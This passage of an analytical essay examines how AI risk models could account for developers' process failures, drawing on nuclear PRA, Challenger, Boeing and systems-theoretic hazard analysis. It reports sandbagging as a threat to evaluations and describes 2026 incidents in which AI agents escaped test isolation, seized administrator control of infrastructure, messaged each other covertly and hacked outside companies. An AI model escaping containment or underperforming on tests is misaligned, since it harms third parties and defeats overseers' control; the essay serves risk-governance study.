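None of the four factors in step 2 describes the developer, whose testing affects the estimates only through the scores in step 4. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on accurate evaluations. Their main worry is under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, either because they put in too little effort or because the model deliberately does badly (sandbagging). Either would make the estimates too low in every scenario at once. They expect that the probability of under-elicitation, if a risk model included it, would dominate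 every other parameter.

A developer that puts in less effort than it planned has had a process failure. The method therefore explicitly assumes that testing was done properly, although its inventors think that violating this assumption could matter more than anything they modelled. They list the problem as future work.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against using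 the exact numbers for decisions yet.

They also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they are using a modified open-weight model. The estimate would therefore be the same whether the developer maintained its safeguards carefully or switched them all off. Poor testing could still distort the estimate, because a benchmark score that was too low would make the AI look less useful to attackers.

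*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network instead, to estimate how close the risk is to a level that society shouldn't tolerate. One variable might be how autonomously a model can act, with an arrow to another variable, how easily an attacker could scale up an attack. Where data are scarce, experts supply the starting probabilities, and the analyst weights each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, an estimate of 20% with the weight of ten observations counts as two occurrences in ten cases. If the event then occurs in three of the next ten real cases, the combined estimate is five in twenty, or 25%.

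Jackson and colleagues want the network to reflect AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defensive measures and the setting in which people use the model. Safeguards therefore fit naturally into it, and an analyst could add an arrow from the developer's conduct to the state of those safeguards. They also mention that OpenAI once proposed a numerical threshold for cyber risk, a more than twofold time saving for an operator, and later removed it for unknown reasons. They use this example to discuss how developers write thresholds. A model of the developer would also have to include the probability of such a change.

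The banded method of Wisakanto and colleagues has a simpler structure. As Murray and colleagues quote it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

This formula has no separate factor for the developer. An assessor who expected the developer to neglect its safeguards would have to raise the probability of misuse, and a reader could not tell how much of the result came from that expectation. The method does require assessors to document their assumptions, so they could list "the developer keeps its filters running" as a condition.

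The 22 experts at the workshop didn't take up the question either, nor did Jackson and colleagues in their paper on it. They group the field's open questions under model structure, scope, evidence, validation and governance. A developer's failure to follow its own safety process isn't among these questions or the paper's research priorities. The nearest points are a concern that developers publicise good results and not failures, and a warning that they have commercial reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Both concern what developers report rather than whether they ran the test.

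### Too little data for another variable

The practical argument for leaving the developer out is that modellers already have too little data for the variables they include. Many workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worth adding. Jackson and colleagues warn that a very detailed model can look accurate even when its output depends heavily on assumptions with little evidence behind them. Extra variables may also be correlated with the existing ones, and most current models ignore such correlations.

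Adding an input to a Bayesian network can quickly increase the number of probabilities the analyst needs. If a yes-or-no variable depends on three other yes-or-no variables, the analyst needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. Adding schedule pressure as a fourth makes it sixteen. Expert time is also scarce. For each value that depends on the AI's ability, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence at each of roughly five levels of ability. Each expert therefore gives about twenty numbers per value, and a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

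Murray and colleagues rejected detailed attack trees in their cyber study partly for this reason. A tree for just one computer network would have needed data that hardly exist and perhaps more expert estimates than anyone could collect. They asked instead for the overall chance that an attacker succeeds at each tactic. A developer's conduct might likewise be easier to judge as a whole than as a chain of deadlines, budgets and meetings.

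However, leaving a variable out of an estimate still gives it a value. An estimate that assumes the developer runs every test sets the probability of a skipped test to zero, and there are no good data to support that value either. This is harmless if the analyst labels the result as conditional, but anyone who then compares it with a limit on the public's total risk is assuming that the developer will in fact run every test.

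How much the missing variable matters depends on the rest of the chain. In the invented example, knowing nothing about whether the developer runs the evaluation changes the estimate by at most a factor of five. That difference could fit within one of the tenfold bands that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest, so an analyst using such bands could reasonably leave the variable out.

Now suppose that a developer that skips the evaluation also releases the model without its other safeguards, and that this raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5. The total is then 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, fifty times the technical estimate. A shortage of data is therefore a good reason to leave out variables with small effects, which analysts can identify by trying extreme values, but not to leave out a variable that might dominate the result, as Murray and colleagues expect of under-elicitation.

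### When good habits have uncertain effects

An analyst also needs to know whether an organisational trait raises or lowers the risk, which is not always obvious. Peters and colleagues, who worked at the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, discussed this in a 2019 presentation whose title ends "Twisting Knobs and Beyond". The knobs are the probabilities of the basic events. Peters and colleagues say that an analyst can, in principle, represent many effects of the organisation by raising or lowering these probabilities.

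The presentation then gives three cases in which a good safety trait had an uncertain effect on the risk to the public. Concern for workers' safety kept staff indoors at the Turkey Point plant in 1992 and led to a reactor trip, a rapid shutdown, at Point Beach in 2000. At Blayais in France in 1999, caution about the year-2000 computer bug led to a non-standard shutdown. The presentation gives each case a single line and doesn't estimate how much the risk changed. The effects are hard to judge because staff who stay indoors are safer themselves but can't attend to equipment outside, and a precautionary shutdown can put a plant into a state that its operators know less well.

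Plant crews can practise for particular accidents or build general habits, such as checking several instruments, but time spent on one leaves less for the other. An analyst who lowered every error probability because a plant had "good training" might set them too low for the accident that actually happened. An AI developer could face a similar trade-off if it kept outside testers away from a dangerous model for fear of leaks.

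These examples are a good argument against giving a developer one score for safety culture and applying it everywhere, but they are much less relevant to process failures. Concern for safety can lead people to act in several different ways, whereas a skipped evaluation can't detect anything. An analyst could therefore model whether the evaluation took place, since the direction of that effect is clear, and describe the culture in a separate audit.

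Peters and colleagues also asked whether adjusting the probabilities in a model is enough, since a bad organisation might cause a kind of accident that the model doesn't contain. They suggested looking for such accident sequences in what happened at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If a sequence is missing from the model, the analyst has no probability to increase, and multiplying the final total wouldn't reveal the omission. An audit would at least give somebody a chance to notice it.

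In their staff presentation, which was not a Commission decision, they called the treatment of organisational factors in PRA a "long-standing grand challenge". A technical solution seemed possible, but they didn't know whether the benefits would justify the cost, and the NRC's research office was still considering whether to pursue it. They thought analysts could propose links between organisational traits and basic events but still needed theory and evidence to support those links. The survey and component data they presented did not settle the matter.

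The benefit is unknown but could still be large. The NRC can also wait more easily than an AI regulator could, because it already inspects plants and rates their performance. This gives it a separate input even if the risk model leaves the organisation out. Without an equivalent for AI developers, a regulator whose model left out the organisation would not take it into account at all.

### Counting the organisation twice

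As the critics of explicit models point out, observed failure rates already include some of the organisation's influence, so an analyst can count it twice. For example, the earlier pump with an omega of 0.5 fails 0.15 times a year in service. That rate already includes the organisation's share, so multiplying it by 1.5 gives 0.225, which is 50% too high. The correct method is to split the observed rate and change only the organisational part.

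Ghosh and Apostolakis write that organisational effects "may be implicitly captured to some extent" in the uncertainty ranges that analysts give to failure rates. A risk estimate could therefore double-count these effects or omit some of them. In one event they describe, a single weakness in how managers set priorities led to failures in a start-up boiler and an unrelated valve. Separate failure rates for boilers and valves wouldn't show that connection, and risk assessments don't usually model it, so including it would add missing information.

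Double counting can occur in risk estimates for AI developers even though they have no long operating record, because expert judgement, like a record, can already reflect the developer's conduct. Murray and colleagues observe that people answering a broad question draw on implicit knowledge of how things usually turn out. If an analyst asks how likely it is that a dangerous model will reach the public without proper safeguards, a well-informed expert will already be thinking of rushed tests and ignored warnings. Adding a separate probability for rushed tests would count them again. The analyst can avoid this by asking the expert to assume that the developer completed every test, and then asking separately how likely that is.

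A pessimistic assumption can have the same effect. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Increasing their estimates because a developer might neglect its filters would add a failure they have already assumed.

Test data could cause the problem too. If researchers estimated how often evaluations miss a danger by comparing developers' published results with later findings, their figure, like an operating record, would include the effect of any shortcuts the developers had taken. The analyst would have to separate the rushed evaluations from the complete ones before adding a variable for rushing. The invented chain doesn't need this step, because its one-in-five miss rate applies only to evaluations carried out properly.

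Double counting is therefore a reason to define each probability precisely, but it doesn't show that the developer should be handled outside the model. A final adjustment is more likely to cause double counting than an explicit variable, because the person choosing the multiplier may not know which failures the experts considered when estimating the total.

### Checking the technical estimate on its own

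An outside reviewer can check a purely technical estimate by rerunning a benchmark, looking up the historical attack rates and asking another specialist about each step. Two people who disagree about a company's honesty can still agree on the estimate and see that their remaining dispute is about the company. If the analyst has mixed an opinion of the management into the total, the two people may argue about the total without discovering why they differ.

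Murray and colleagues tested this kind of checking by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with their supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer and three false figures don't prove much, but they suggest that a specialist can catch errors in estimates about attacks. The same specialist would find it much harder to catch a false figure for how often a company cuts its tests short, because the evidence is inside the company.

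Developers would also have a conflict of interest in modelling their own conduct. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce at least the first version of the risk model. If that version included the developer's own conduct, the developer would have to publish a probability that it will break its own rules, and would have a strong incentive to choose a low one. A separate audit could replace the developer's judgement on this point.

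But the technical estimate itself depends on the organisation, because it uses the results of the developer's tests. If the testers stopped early, a reviewer could check every formula, agree with every expert and still approve a number that was far too low. Rerunning the benchmark would help only if the reviewer had access to the model and enough time to test it properly. Otherwise, to vouch for the estimate, the reviewer has to find out how long the tests ran, which version of the model they covered and what the testers left out.

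## The case against assigning probabilities to organisational failure

When a reviewer discovers what the testers left out, the developer can correct the omission straight away. Some safety engineers would use such findings only to repair the organisation. They think that converting them into a probability adds little and may mislead. The best-known advocate of this view is Nancy Leveson of MIT, whose account of how accidents happen underlies much of system-theoretic hazard analysis.

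### Accidents in which nothing failed

PRA mostly combines the probabilities of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson argues that some accidents happen without any component failing, because every component does what its requirements specify. The landing legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so a fault tree with entries for broken legs and faulty software would have missed the accident.

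Leveson extends the argument to organisations using the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as officers often did. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light for them. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open, but the *Herald* was moving fast in shallow water, and its undivided car deck let the water run to one side. Different people had chosen the ship's design, the berth and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine.

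The ferry is a weaker example than the lander because a crewman who sleeps through his duty has failed in the ordinary sense, and an analyst could have included that failure as a basic event. The combination would have been much harder to foresee.

Leveson's strongest example against PRA is a US Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. An operator pressed the button to open the first valve and the indicator lights came on, so he left the backup alone. The valve had not opened, and the system exploded. The lights were wired to show only that power had reached the valve, not whether it had opened. An extensive PRA had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had left out the possibility of a wiring error.

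She concludes that analysts have no effective way to include management and safety culture in PRA, "despite many well-intentioned efforts to do so". They either omit these factors or make up a number. She adds that if they knew enough to measure flaws in management or safety culture, they would do better to fix them.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, also questions PRA's record. She finds very little scientific evidence that validates it, and cites comparisons in which different groups calculated very different accident frequencies for the same system. Boeing had assumed that a dangerous battery event would occur on its 787 once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. These are good reasons to distrust small calculated probabilities, but the battery is a physical component,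 so its failures don't show that estimates about organisations are any worse.

Her more fundamental objection is that many of the errors behind accidents aren't random. A wiring mistake is either there or it isn't, so in her view it has no likelihood to estimate. This seems too strong. A doctor who knows how often similar patients have a disease can reasonably say that a patient has a 30% chance of already having it. Estimates for organisations are difficult because there are few similar cases, and better records might reduce this lack of evidence.

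### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began to study the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers". But in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explains that the supposed violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". For example, according to a passage of hers in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the investigating commission mistook NASA's waivers, which were a formal process, for reckless decisions to drop a requirement.

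Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers kept finding erosion on the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. They recorded and reviewed the damage and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle kept flying. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped a little every time without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: repeated departures from a safety norm come to seem acceptable because no disaster follows. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

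Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same process. They draw four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever asks for caution.
- People treat past success as evidence of safety.
- Divisions between departments keep warnings from those who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
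- Regulators grow close to the companies they oversee and lose their independence.

They argue that all four are now present at AI developers. For instance, safety researchers and product teams work under different incentives, and developers write, apply and enforce the policies meant to constrain them.

### Compliance without safety

Barkett and colleagues claim that an organisation can comply fully with all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. They cite Challenger, Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as evidence.

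Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was cheaper and spared airlines costly simulator training. The new model had larger engines that changed its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development Boeing gave MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Boeing and the FAA later maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional inquiry, in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

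The three cases support the claim unevenly. Challenger supports it best, if Vaughan is right about NASA's rules. Boeing's compliance was partly nominal, because the inquiry also found that the company had withheld crucial information from the FAA, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Republicans on the committee rejected the inquiry's conclusion that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, Rappler reported.

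Three Mile Island is a poor example of an accident under full compliance. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe operators whose informal workarounds had drifted far from the written procedures. *Engineering a Safer World*, however, lists it among accidents that happened because operators followed the instructions in their training. Both accounts could be true of different actions, but neither describes full compliance.

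Barkett and colleagues say that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. They chose accidents that had been exhaustively investigated, so their sample excludes organisations that drifted without an accident and those that followed sound rules and stayed safe. They also concede that the evidence on AI developers is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, since a developer may rewrite its safety framework because it has learned something. To distinguish the two, they suggest looking at many revisions together. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, whereas those that reflect drift should follow events such as a competitor's launch.

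Even one convincing case is a problem for a risk model that records only whether the developer completed a step. In the invented chain from earlier, a complete evaluation misses one dangerous model in five, and the total risk is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the testers now judge each new model against the last one released instead of a fixed limit. After several releases, they still run every test on schedule but miss half of the dangerous models. The total risk is now 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. The entry in the risk model is still "evaluation completed", so the analyst still reports 1 in 1,000.

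In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. The operating manual required the plant to keep the chemical refrigerated at no more than 5°C, and an alarm was meant to sound at 11°C. The plant turned off the refrigeration to save money, and its managers then raised the alarm threshold to 20°C to suit the warmer tank. A record of whether the alarm was working and whether it had sounded would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

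An analyst can partly solve this by replacing the yes-or-no variable with a measure of how well the check works, such as the share of dangerous models it catches. The argument therefore refutes models that record only whether the check was completed. It doesn't refute richer quantitative models, but those depend on someone noticing that the check has got worse.

### Three analyses of a generic AI developer

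*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses three methods to look for such weaknesses without assigning probabilities. It examines an AI developer whose own staff use an AI agent to write code. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

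| Method | What the analyst studies | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | A document describing how an organisation is meant to work | Missing responsibilities, missing feedback and poor coordination |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who controls what, and what information they get back | Orders that are dangerous when someone gives them, omits them, mistimes them or ends them at the wrong point |
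| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | The activities that make up everyday work and how they depend on one another | Ordinary variations that combine into a dangerous result |

Carlucci and colleagues based their description of a composite developer on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and laws in California and the European Union. For the first method, they turned this description into a table of 21 rows, each listing a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. In one row, for example, a human reviewer approves or rejects a change to the company's shared code after seeing the change and the results of automated checks. Carlucci and colleagues wrote "absent" where the public documents didn't supply an entry.

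The exercise identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Published documents describe the technical controls in fair detail but give much less detail on who sets policy and who coordinates the work. Three patterns stand out in the composite developer's governance.

Four actions in the documents have no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting a model the company no longer trusts, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

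The documents identify four technical controls that enforce rules on the model, but not who writes or updates the rules. Reviewers examine changes one at a time, so a long series of small relaxations could pass without anyone considering their total effect. NASA's successive reviews of the O-rings had the same weakness.

A senior safety executive may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues find no official with a matching power to cut a deployment back. This gap looks narrower than they suggest, because their own table also lists the same executive as able to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The clearer omission is that nobody is named to halt or limit a model already in use when confidence in it drops.

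These are gaps in the public record, and a company may have filled them internally. The composite could also hide gaps, since an entry missing from one company's documents may appear in another's.

The other two methods show how a developer with a complete organisation chart could still fail. With STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified a case in which the person in charge correctly sees that a model must be stopped, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the order comes after the harm. With FRAM, they found that the same safety staff and managers set the rules for several activities at once. Exceptions can accumulate, and review requirements can stay the same while the workload grows, each for a sensible reason. Several protections then weaken together, although none has failed. Applying FRAM properly requires observing people at work, but the team had only public documents,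 so they have not confirmed that any developer drifts in this way.

### Why quantification might fail for loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out probabilities. First, cyber-risk modellers can use an established catalogue of attackers' tactics to divide an attack into steps, but nothing similar exists for loss of control. Second, no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so the historical rate is zero. Third, tests of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, are still too immature to supply reliable inputs.

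The zero rate is the least persuasive of these arguments. Rasmussen's team also had no meltdown on record for the type of commercial reactor it studied, so it worked from smaller events. That method required knowing the steps to a meltdown and having data for many of them, so the lack of a similar breakdown for organisational failure is the more serious obstacle. Some data may be starting to accumulate, since Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which an AI developer's agents escaped containment.

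The three reasons apply specifically to loss of control. They don't show that an analyst should avoid assigning a probability to a skipped evaluation in a model of human misuse, where the steps are better understood.

Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate likelihood or severity even for the hazards they found, because doing so from public documents "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave ranking the hazards to people inside a developer who can see its incident history and its reviewers' workload.

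### What a regulator could do with a list of hazards

Suppose a regulator decides that no developer may impose more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. A list of 50 gaps in a developer's processes can't show whether it meets that limit. Counting the gaps wouldn't help, because 40 of them might be trivial, while another developer's only gap might be that nobody can stop a dangerous release.

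The regulator could instead write a rule that an inspector can check without probabilities, such as requiring every safety action to have a named owner. But a company could again comply without becoming safer, just by writing a name in a box. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes a similar point about official critics, who may provide only the appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence, information or influence over decisions. A better check would be a drill in which the named person has to halt a model that employees are using.

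Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Language models suggested many of their candidate scenarios, and they treat the list as incomplete. They respond that these methods record each judgement so that others can inspect it. The comparisons Leveson cites show that PRA has a similar problem, and disagreement may do less damage to a hazard analysis. Two teams can merge different lists of hazards and check every item, but they can't sensibly settle on a middle value when their probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred.

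Leveson's advice to fix flaws instead of measuring them works well when the repair is cheap, like rewiring an indicator light. It helps less when a developer can fix only five of 50 problems this year. The shuttle study was useful because it showed which small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk, which an unweighted list can't do. To choose what to monitor, Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and checking whether they still hold. At an AI developer, one assumption might be that reviewers have time to read what they approve. She adds that someone must be obliged to act on a bad result. Auditors had reported many of Bhopal's defects two years before the leak, but nobody made sure that the plant corrected them.

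### From hazards to variables

The two approaches can also be used in sequence, with hazard analysis to find the paths to an accident and then a quantitative model to weigh them. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson herself takes a step in this direction by applying hazard analysis to a grid on which engineers commonly rate dangers by severity and likelihood, although she also calls estimating future changes to a system "essentially impossible".

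The invented chain has an obvious place for such a contribution, because it left out the cases in which the evaluation catches the danger. Carlucci and colleagues found that no one was named as having the power to halt a model, and that the decision procedure could delay the order until it was too late. An analyst could use these findings to add a variable for whether the developer acts on a warning in time, and use STPA's categories to list the ways the developer could fail to do so.

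Suppose the developer fails to act in time on one warning in ten, and the attacker's chance of success is still 0.05. The evaluation catches four dangerous models in five, so the new path adds

$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0004$$

to the original 0.001, for a total of 0.0014. The risk rises by 40% because of a path that the first model didn't contain. The hazard analysis supplies the path, but the one-in-ten figure still has to come from somewhere else.

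An analyst would instead represent the drift that the team found with FRAM as an arrow from the people who set the rules to the failure probability of every protection those rules govern. Gradual change is harder to fit into a tree of separate events, so the analyst might need a simulation over time like the one in SoTeRiA.

Some hazards should be fixed rather than assigned a probability. If anyone at NASA had noticed that the Mars Polar Lander's software would mistake unfolding legs for a landing, the sensible response would have been to correct the software before launch. Probabilities are more useful for hazards that remain after such fixes, like the delay while a company decides whether a warning is real. A developer can shorten that delay but can't remove it, so it has to judge how much delay is safe.

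## How often developers' safety processes have failed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took about eight weeks to contain AI agents after staff noticed they were getting internet access that the company had meant to block. Staff noticed the problem in late May, and OpenAI contained the agents on 20 July, a week after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

Anyone who wants process failures included in a risk estimate needs to show that they happen often enough, and do enough harm, to change the result. The events of 2026 provide a lot of evidence, but its quality varies. Developers have admitted some failures. Outsiders have documented others by reading internal messages or comparing published documents. The rest are allegations, most of which the developers deny.

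### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on the two models escaped the isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They expected to find material there that would help them with the test.

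OpenAI published a technical report in August with enough dates to show where someone could have intervened:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store to exchange messages with other agents, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
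- On 5 July, another alert followed a crash of the software store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, a further alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it linked its own agents to the attack.

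Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Responders investigated the June alert before they let the test continue, so "ignored" is too harsh a word. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker admission than The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Nobody can be sure that stopping one evaluation in June would have prevented an attack that began in other evaluations two weeks later. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages, although one team had seen some of them in May.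 This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to classify. Responders had acted quickly, and the agents next escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, which suggests technical risk. But OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and before its leaders understood how the agents were cooperating, when a more cautious team might have waited.

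OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That left isolation and monitoring as the only protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that published evaluations may not represent how developers use their models. An estimate of technical risk for the released product, with its safeguards on, would not have covered this test.

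The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw these messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no further security measures rests on the employees' word. According to a summary published with one copy of the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

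The reported reply is unusually direct evidence for the first step in the chain described earlier, in which schedule pressure leads to a weaker check. It is less clear that more monitoring would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI's existing tools did raise alerts in June and early July, and the problem was how people interpreted them. The company has since promised to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and, CyberScoop reports, alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. Those alerts will still fail if the people who receive them decide that the test can continue.

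California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of the escape, which is close to what OpenAI has admitted. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. This second claim is only an allegation, but it is more damaging because breaking a rule is harder to excuse than misjudging an alert.

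An OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on any of this when the state filed the suit, International Business Times UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

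### Test environments left open

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Its staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the hacks alongside similar cases at Meta and Google.

Anthropic gave more detail as it prepared to go public. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions called for web access to be off. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the company's filing, four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access to a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data.

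This is a clear case of a check carried out wrongly, because the plan was sound but the set-up didn't match it. Testing the connection before each run would probably have caught the error. Anthropic has also acknowledged that the models ran without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions, which may help explain why a session could last more than a day. The company notified those affected, suspended some evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

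Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave the model internet access during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. On 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies four months earlier, in May, also during a test of its cyber abilities. KTVU gives no cause for Google's case, so the test may have been set up incorrectly, or the model may have got past a sound set-up.

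At these four companies, evaluations put capable models, often with their safeguards off, in a position to harm outsiders. The invented chain used so far omits this possibility, because in it an evaluation can only reduce the risk, and the worst a developer can do is skip it. A risk model that includes the developer therefore needs a path to harm that starts with an evaluation, as well as one that starts with a release.

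### Risk assessments that OpenAI did not publish

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by leaving these ratings out. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Anyone can confirm the omissions in the safety reports OpenAI published with the models. Whether they broke the law is in dispute, and OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied.

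OpenAI did assess the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The company says the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

The published documents don't show whether OpenAI did the missing work privately, and the answer affects a risk estimate. If staff assessed loss of control and acted on what they found, the public faces no extra danger, although outsiders have less information. If nobody assessed it, OpenAI skipped a check on the same kind of danger its agents were demonstrating that summer.

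### Promises that developers rewrote

In February 2026, Anthropic openly lowered a standard in its safety framework, without breaking any rule, by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new text, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

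The change also makes the standard depend on other companies. Analysts could once tell from the framework alone whether Anthropic would stop for lack of safeguards, but now they also have to estimate how close the nearest rival is and how Anthropic would judge the gap.

Even so, Anthropic has paused some training since dropping the pledge. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported one such halt at the start of September. The probability of a pause is therefore above zero without the pledge, but the decision rests with whoever runs the company at the time, and the company's behaviour in one summer is weak evidence of what it will do in the next.

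OpenAI seems to be giving outside evaluators less access than it publicly promised. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving them "employee level" access. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot programme "appears much more restrictive" than the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

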